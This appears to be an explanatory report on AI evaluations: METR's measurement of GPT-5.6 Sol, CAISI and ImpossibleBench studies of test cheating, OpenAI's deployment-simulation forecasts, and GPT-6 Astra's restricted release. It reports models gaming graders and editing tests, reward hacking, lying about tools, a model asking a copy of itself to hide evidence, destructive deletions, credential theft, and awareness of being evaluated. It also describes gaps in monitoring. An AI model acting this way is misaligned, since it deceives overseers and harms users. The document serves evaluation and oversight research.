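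METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In some runs, it obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR thinks that how often a model cheats can depend on the wording of the prompts as well as on the model.

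A toy example shows how a few such runs can change the estimate. Suppose a model attempts eight tasks once each, with lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 16, 32 and 32 hours. It solves the four shortest honestly, cheats on both 16-hour tasks and one 32-hour task, and fails the other 32-hour task. With β fixed at 1 for simplicity, the chance of success is *h* / (*h* + *t*). The best-fitting *h* makes the eight predicted chances add up to the number of successes.

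If cheating counts as failure, there are four successes, and *h* is about 8.4 hours:

0.89 + 0.81 + 0.68 + 0.51 + 0.34 + 0.34 + 0.21 + 0.21 ≈ 4

If cheating counts as success, the chances have to add up to seven. That requires the curve to give even a 32-hour task a chance of about 73%, which pushes *h* up to 88 hours. METR's real calculation also estimates β and gives less weight to each task in a group of similar ones, but its three results are spread out in much the same way:

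| How cheating runs count | Toy example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 8 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 27 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | 88 hours | over 270 hours | none given |

METR had earlier measured Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. So GPT-5.6 Sol was either somewhat behind the leading model or far ahead of it, depending on how METR counted cheating.

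METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This suits a customer who wants a job done as instructed. It is less suitable for judging how dangerous a model is, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. If the cheating runs are counted as successes, the estimate may be too high, because the model is credited with days of work it didn't do.

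Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. It also assumes that the model is equally likely to cheat whether or not it could have succeeded honestly. The best remedy is probably to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, but an evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and a model that is good at finding loopholes may find new ones.

### How evaluators find cheating

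METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. An unflagged run stays in the data as a success.

Missed cases therefore raise the estimate. If reviewers in the toy example catch only two of the three cheating runs and count those as failures, the horizon is about 16 hours instead of 8. If they catch all three but also wrongly flag one honest success, the horizon falls to about 4 hours.

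The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, built a similar review system to search its old test records. Three language models read each transcript, along with a list of known forms of cheating, examples of what does and doesn't count, and a description of the intended solution. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5. People then check every case of successful cheating.

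CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can discard false alarms but can't recover missed cases. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers were considerably more reliable when given a description of the intended solution. Without one, they often mistook an unusual but honest solution for a shortcut.

### What CAISI counted and how much it found

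Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that makes the result invalid. The model doesn't have to break a stated rule. According to NIST's *Background*, cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model knew it was doing something wrong.

This definition avoids the question of what a language model understands. It also means a high rate of cheating may partly reflect careless instructions. CAISI, for example, found that it had never told models not to look up answers to one set of hacking puzzles. The models' searches made the scores less valid, but are weak evidence that the models would disobey a user.

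CAISI distinguishes between finding the solution somewhere the evaluator didn't intend, such as on a website, and satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task. It found these rates in records of models from 2025 and earlier:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking-competition puzzles) | Found answers online | at least 0.3% |
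| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | at least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | at least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws; CAISI's own version) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | at least 4.8% |

The figures are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases. They also exclude failed attempts, which CAISI found were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer instead of solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests, but this didn't help because the harness restores the original tests before scoring the code.

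The high rate on CVE-Bench is probably due as much to the benchmark as to the models. It has only 15 tasks, and several models found ways around the same few tasks. After its review, CAISI decided to run coding tests without internet access and wrote clearer rules for several benchmarks.

CAISI suggests discarding runs by hand when cheating is rare and building a check into the scoring when it is common. At the rates in the table, discarding the runs with cheating would barely change most scores. METR could not do the same with GPT-5.6 Sol because the cheating was concentrated where METR had the least data.

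### Tests that no honest answer can pass

A model that rarely cheats successfully may still be willing to cheat, since it may have had no opportunity or no need. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured willingness more directly in *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, and changed the tests to contradict the written description. For example, if the description asks for a function that adds two numbers, an altered test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. They told the model to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong. A model can pass only by ignoring the description, so the ideal score is zero.

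The researchers either changed a single expected result in the tests or added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that no consistent program could pass both. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems are smaller and self-contained, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with a single changed result. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

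These rates are far above CAISI's partly because the models could read and edit the tests and try again after failing. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, as the ordinary SWE-bench does, successful cheating fell almost to zero. The models also had no honest way to pass, so the 76% rate doesn't measure how often GPT-5 cheats on tasks it can solve.

On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt helped much less, reducing GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%. Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for a person cut its SWE-bench rate from 54% to 9%, but this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. These results support METR's caution about attributing all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating to the model.

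Impossible tasks also let an evaluator measure how much cheating its reviewers miss, because any model that passes must have cheated. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read transcripts of successful cheating. The two models caught 86–89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the reviewer accepted a model's claim that it had matched a wrong test for "backward compatibility".

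If a reviewer catches half of the known cases of cheating, an evaluator should assume that the reviewer also misses about half of the real cases, as long as they are similar to the known ones. METR's process also includes keyword searches and several people, so it probably misses less, but METR has not published a detection rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. If reviewers missed some cheating on the long tasks, even the estimate of 11.3 hours counts some cheating as success.

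### How METR judged the model without a score

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It also judged that the model had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which gave no reason to expect a model far beyond the best existing ones.

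The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

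But equal multiples don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data about their internal use of AI to argue that METR's measure greatly overstates the length of real research tasks a model can handle. If he is right, METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not automate AI research is even better supported.

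But the trend would have led to the same prediction for any leading model of June 2026, including one that had made an unexpected leap. Only the benchmark scores were evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and they came from OpenAI. If the model had cheated on those tests too, its scores would have been too high, which would not undermine a finding that it was no great leap. Such a finding would be less reliable if OpenAI had left out an unusually high score. There is no sign that it did, but readers cannot check this from METR's post.

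METR also looked at whether the model behaves as OpenAI intends. It had access to the model's raw reasoning, the unedited text a model writes before it answers, and interpreted that text itself. It learned of incidents from OpenAI's internal use only when the company's monitoring caught them and OpenAI passed them on.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR says this review was meant only to check for confidential information and didn't lead it to change its conclusions or tone. METR could freely publish the parts that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

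OpenAI had the same right of approval over METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gave a usable horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. That right matters more when a report has no usable horizon, because readers then depend more on evidence they can't see. METR had a similar problem in November 2026 after a study inside Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's statement that some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk were redacted.

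### Whether visible cheating is reassuring

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR takes this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It gives OpenAI credit for monitoring internal use, sharing incidents, and not training the model on its written reasoning. Penalising bad intentions in that reasoning might only teach the model to stop writing them down.

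The weakness of this argument is that nobody can count the misconduct that monitoring missed. Catching clumsy cheating is little evidence that monitoring would catch careful cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* adds that the model mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, which could mean that it recognized tests less often or that it was less likely to mention them when it did.

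Written reasoning may also become less informative as models learn to do more without it. *Think Fast*, an earlier study of tasks that models complete without writing out their reasoning, gave a median prediction that time horizons on such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's next flagship model probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

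METR warns that a successor that showed much less misconduct could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents at OpenAI, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR says that no ordinary evaluation before release could establish whether a model had learned to evade detection, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

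METR can coherently be concerned both by a model that misbehaves and by one that doesn't, although this might seem to make its position impossible to refute. How reassuring a clean record is depends on how good the monitoring is. Suppose that evaluators initially think a model equally likely to be well behaved or not, and that a well-behaved model always has a clean record. If monitoring would catch a badly behaved model 90% of the time, a clean record reduces the chance of bad behaviour from 50% to 9%. If it would catch only 20% of such models, the chance falls only to 44%. At any given detection rate, a clean record is somewhat reassuring. It becomes a cause for concern only if there is also reason to think that the detection rate has dropped, which evaluators can test by planting known misconduct, much as Zhong and colleagues did.

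flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a post on a critical blog, accuses METR of presenting an old problem as new to justify more access for itself. The problem is certainly old. The post traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960, and METR does have an interest in being the organisation that gets the access. But neither point shows that outsiders could do the checking without it.

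### METR's newer tests

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". METR has added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

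Longer tasks should help with the shortage of data above 16 hours, but they don't prevent cheating. Some of the open-ended tasks give models less opportunity to cheat. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers, rather than an automatic grader that models could exploit, scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

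## Testing new OpenAI models on past user conversations

METR's tests could show that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats, but not how often a model misbehaves when ordinary people use it. OpenAI tries to estimate that rate before release by giving a new model conversations that people have had with an old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and they checked its forecasts against the responses users received after release.

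### How the simulation works

Suppose that a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare two phone contracts, and then asked which would be cheaper over three years. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to the second question, deletes GPT-5.2's reply and has GPT-5.4 write a new one. It repeats this with a large random sample of conversations:

1. Researchers sample user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything up to and including each message.
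2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers write a grader for each new kind, which is a prompt telling a language model what to look for. They then freeze all the graders.
5. The graders count how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
6. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

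The candidate model writes only one reply per conversation, so the user never reacts to that reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations were with four releases in the GPT-5 series, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. For that model, the graders tracked 20 behaviours, including 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. Most of the others were kinds of deception, such as lying about tools.

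### How far off the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues mostly describe a forecast by its multiplicative error, which is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

For hateful content, the researchers forecast 25.1 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the graders later found 39.0. The error is 39.0 / 25.1, or about 1.6, and a forecast of 61 would have been too high by the same factor. The researchers add half a case to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so zero cases in 200,000 replies becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

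The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column shows the error of a much simpler forecast, which assumes that GPT-5.4 will behave exactly as GPT-5.2 did.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of the simulation | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
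| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, with the worst errors potentially about ten times larger.

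### Predicting whether a problem will grow

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, across nine kinds of disallowed content and three model changes. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in seven.

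Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on that test, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right on nine out of ten predictions and the challenging prompts on seven out of ten, which is a small margin.

The factor of 1.5 also makes the result look more useful than it would be in practice, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Someone deciding on a release would have to rely on all 27 predictions, of which 20 were correct with the simulation and 16 with the challenging prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* omits this distinction when it reports that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92% of the time.

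Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that ranks fabricated facts as common and extremism as rare will correlate well with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

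### Why assuming no change did as well

The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but it did not. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time (*p* = 0.66).

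For this test, they used a score that measures how surprising the real count is under a forecast. If the forecast rate is *p* and graders find *K* cases in *N* replies, the score is

−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) / *N*

and lower is better. Common behaviours have more influence on the average than rare ones, so three of the 20 behaviours largely decided the result. The simulation gained a lot by foreseeing the rise in lying about tools, but lost slightly more on fabricated facts. Its failure on calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

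Williams and colleagues give two reasons for the overall result. GPT-5.4 often behaved much like GPT-5.2, and the simulation had a bias that mattered most where little had changed. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change. Assuming no change can never reveal a new problem, so the simulation might still be useful even if the two are equally accurate on average.

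The date of a forecast matters too. The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After GPT-5.4's release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes in their comparisons, both of which had favoured the simulation. Their published results for each stage are:

| Forecasts | Closer than assuming no change | *p* | Closer than challenging prompts | *p* |
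|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The main results for GPT-5.4 use the improved simulation. The outcomes could not have influenced the April forecasts, but OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it released the model. The forecasts it had at that time were not significantly better than either alternative.

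The evidence that past conversations predict better than challenging prompts is also weaker than a *p*-value of 0.047 suggests. The researchers say that the result does not count as confirmation, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. They also converted scores on the challenging prompts into rates by fitting a separate line for each kind of content to results from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the challenging prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

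### Calculator hacking

OpenAI's researchers call one form of reward hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, "calculator hacking". The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. The researchers know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic over these releases.

Calculator hacking is both the best example of what the method can find and its worst failure. When the researchers retrospectively simulated GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found the behaviour, so it could have warned OpenAI in advance. This is encouraging, but it is only one, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, which would have led a manager who trusted it to think the problem was nearly solved. Instead,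 the rate more than tripled, to 35.2.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated model runs in different conditions from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again after release. The model and the conversations are the same, so any difference in rate between the new replies and the originals must come from the conditions. The rest of the error comes from using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's.

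Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. In testing, the rate is 10 when GPT-5.4 answers its own users' past conversations again, and 12 when it answers those of GPT-5.2's users. The test conditions lower the rate by a factor of 3 (30 / 10), and the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.2 (12 / 10). These errors partly cancel, so the test on older conversations underestimates the real rate by a factor of 2.5 (30 / 12).

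Unrealistic test conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves users, a problem they have since fixed. Under perfectly realistic conditions, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21.

Changes in what users ask caused less trouble, but they limit how precise any forecast can be. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of this variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

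### Whether a model can recognise the simulation

Realistic conversations also have the advantage of giving a model less reason to think it is being tested. To measure this, Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of the model's work came from real use or an evaluation. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for metagaming (reasoning about graders or monitors).

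| Source of the transcript | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

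The model classified two further sets of tests, both private to OpenAI, as evaluations 98.9% and 99.5% of the time. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 identified almost every AIME transcript as an evaluation but engaged in metagaming in only 1.5% of them. The results for scheming and reward hacking tests are more worrying, because those tests are supposed to show how a model behaves when it isn't thinking about the examiner. The monitors also judged that metagaming affected the model's decisions far more in these tests than in real use.

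The evidence has a gap because GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations in the simulated transcripts. In an actual forecast, the candidate continues a conversation that another model wrote, and a future model might notice the change in style. OpenAI also points out that many of its traditional tests use real conversations and don't have this problem, so the figures near 100% don't describe all its existing safety tests.

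### Coding agents

Simulation is harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other systems hundreds of times in one task. Those systems have changed by the time OpenAI runs the simulation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the damage that OpenAI wants to predict.

OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate model tries to open a file or call a service, the simulator writes the response the real tool would probably have given. It can look at the original run, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses. It also has read-only access to some network services, and can run commands in the copied code if those commands don't depend on anything outside it.

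The researchers tested this on roughly 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees and had the full state of the code for each one. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. Choosing at random would give 50%.

They had refined the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so another judge might do better. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, the judge picked the simulated version 42% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A more direct check than realism is whether a simulated model misbehaves as often as the real one. For GPT-5.4, the two rates matched "just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI.

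In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission or getting round security controls, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of Sol, though the absolute rates were low. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them.

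### A public substitute for private conversations

Outsiders can't normally run these simulations because users' conversations are private. They could instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations each. The resulting estimates of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is enough to suggest where an auditor should look more closely, but hardly enough to justify delaying a release.

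Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested more models in a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, and found that WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, even though the conversations predate the behaviour. But for the six behaviours most closely linked to agents' work, including calculator hacking, the errors were on average about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few tasks of that kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

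Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the graders in this study lost access to it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. Without it, graders found it much harder to tell when a model was concealing its uncertainty, which makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

WildChat can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its conversations to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the WildChat and Petri tests ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios, so the agreement may mean that ordinary chats provide some evidence about serious risks.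 Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more mundane explanation, that common faults such as hallucination largely determine both rankings.

They admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but that judge was also based on an OpenAI model and could have had the same bias. A judge based on another company's model would be a better check.

### What OpenAI did with the forecasts

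OpenAI says it has already used results from these simulations in deployment decisions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, the simulation and the challenging prompts identified different problems. The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would be 40% more common than with GPT-5.5, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, but the score on challenging sexual prompts improved slightly. The share of acceptable replies to challenging gore prompts fell from 80% to 71%, but gore was not among the significant changes in the simulation.

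Both methods could be right, because a model can become worse at handling difficult requests for gore without much effect on the overall rate if users rarely make such requests. The predicted rise in sexual content could also be due to chance, since OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and did not adjust for testing several categories. OpenAI decided that the predicted rise did not materially change the model's risk and released Sol.

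OpenAI now compares the simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rates. If both simulations find only half the cases, the predicted change is still correct. This comparison would not have helped with a fault like calculator hacking if the simulation missed it mainly in the newer model.

The company has been less consistent about checking its forecasts. It published some for GPT-5.5 in April, calling the method "still experimental". By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. Improving the simulation was sensible, but OpenAI could have kept the old version to complete the check. It says it will prioritize such checks for future system cards. Until it does, the evidence that the forecasts work comes mainly from GPT-5.4 and from older releases whose outcomes the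 researchers already knew.

### What the simulation cannot see

Adversarial tests show what a model might do under pressure, but give little indication of how often that will happen. Deployment simulation estimates that frequency, and OpenAI can cover more situations by running more conversations instead of writing a new set of prompts for each. But it can't replace adversarial tests, because a simulation of one million replies would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. If the product writes 100 million replies a day, users will encounter that failure about ten times a day.

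In its experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. For GPT-5.4, the researchers concluded that no new kind occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. They assumed, but have not shown, that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

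Old conversations also miss new uses, because they contain only what people thought was worth asking an older model. If the new model can control a computer or work unattended for a day, people will give it tasks that the sample doesn't include. The study left out temporary chats, business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the missing conversations could have different problems from the rest.

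The check after release cannot reveal a fault in the graders, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the result. If a grader misses half of all cases of a behaviour with a true rate of 40 per 100,000, both the forecast and the measured rate will be 20, and the forecast will look perfect. The forecasts also cover only the 20 tracked behaviours. Sycophancy is not one of them, so the forecasts would not have included the fault that OpenAI's offline tests missed in GPT-4o.

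OpenAI has measured part of this problem for the monitor that reviews its coding agents. It removed one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, to simulate a kind nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at the second of its four severity levels or higher. But it gave fewer than half of them the third level, and human reviewers mainly read cases at the third level or above. OpenAI said it was developing further checks to send unusual lower-level cases to people.

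Many of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to tell deliberate deception from a mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better, but some of the drop could be because its reasoning contains less evidence for the graders to flag.

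Users can notice some of what the graders miss. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) uses a reasoning model to read people's responses to ChatGPT, detect when something has gone wrong and work out what it was. This requires no list of known faults, but it works only after release and only when the user's response reveals the fault.

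## Why GPT-6 Astra was restricted and GPT-6.1 Astra withheld

OpenAI's deployment simulation suggested that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but several other tests gave worrying results. OpenAI released Astra anyway on 3 September 2026, with restrictions. By the end of the month, it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

### What the hacking tests found

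On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level, making it the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. Roughly, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

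OpenAI could not rely on a benchmark score alone. ExploitBench asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, but recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

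OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside testing company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On that evidence alone, Astra might not have been rated Critical, because both of OpenAI's criteria for that rating involve hardened targets. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' results. This was reasonable as well as cautious, because a successful attack proves that a model has the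 ability, and testers who fail may only have needed more time or a better set-up.

### Better behaviour, weaker monitoring

A model that can break into well-protected systems might do so without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

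OpenAI then built a new test from the hardest tasks in the same benchmark, ExploitGym. It added a second target, as bait, in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the bait in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a similar improvement in a simulated research task, where Sol falsified data in 36% of runs and Astra in 0.17%.

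In the simulation of internal coding work, Astra got fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

These results are less reassuring because Astra sometimes noticed that it was being tested. In the simulation, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still did better than Sol when OpenAI excluded every run in which either model showed such awareness, but a model can be aware of a test without writing that down. In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in about half of the samples at maximum effort. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence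 that the model was aligned or misaligned.

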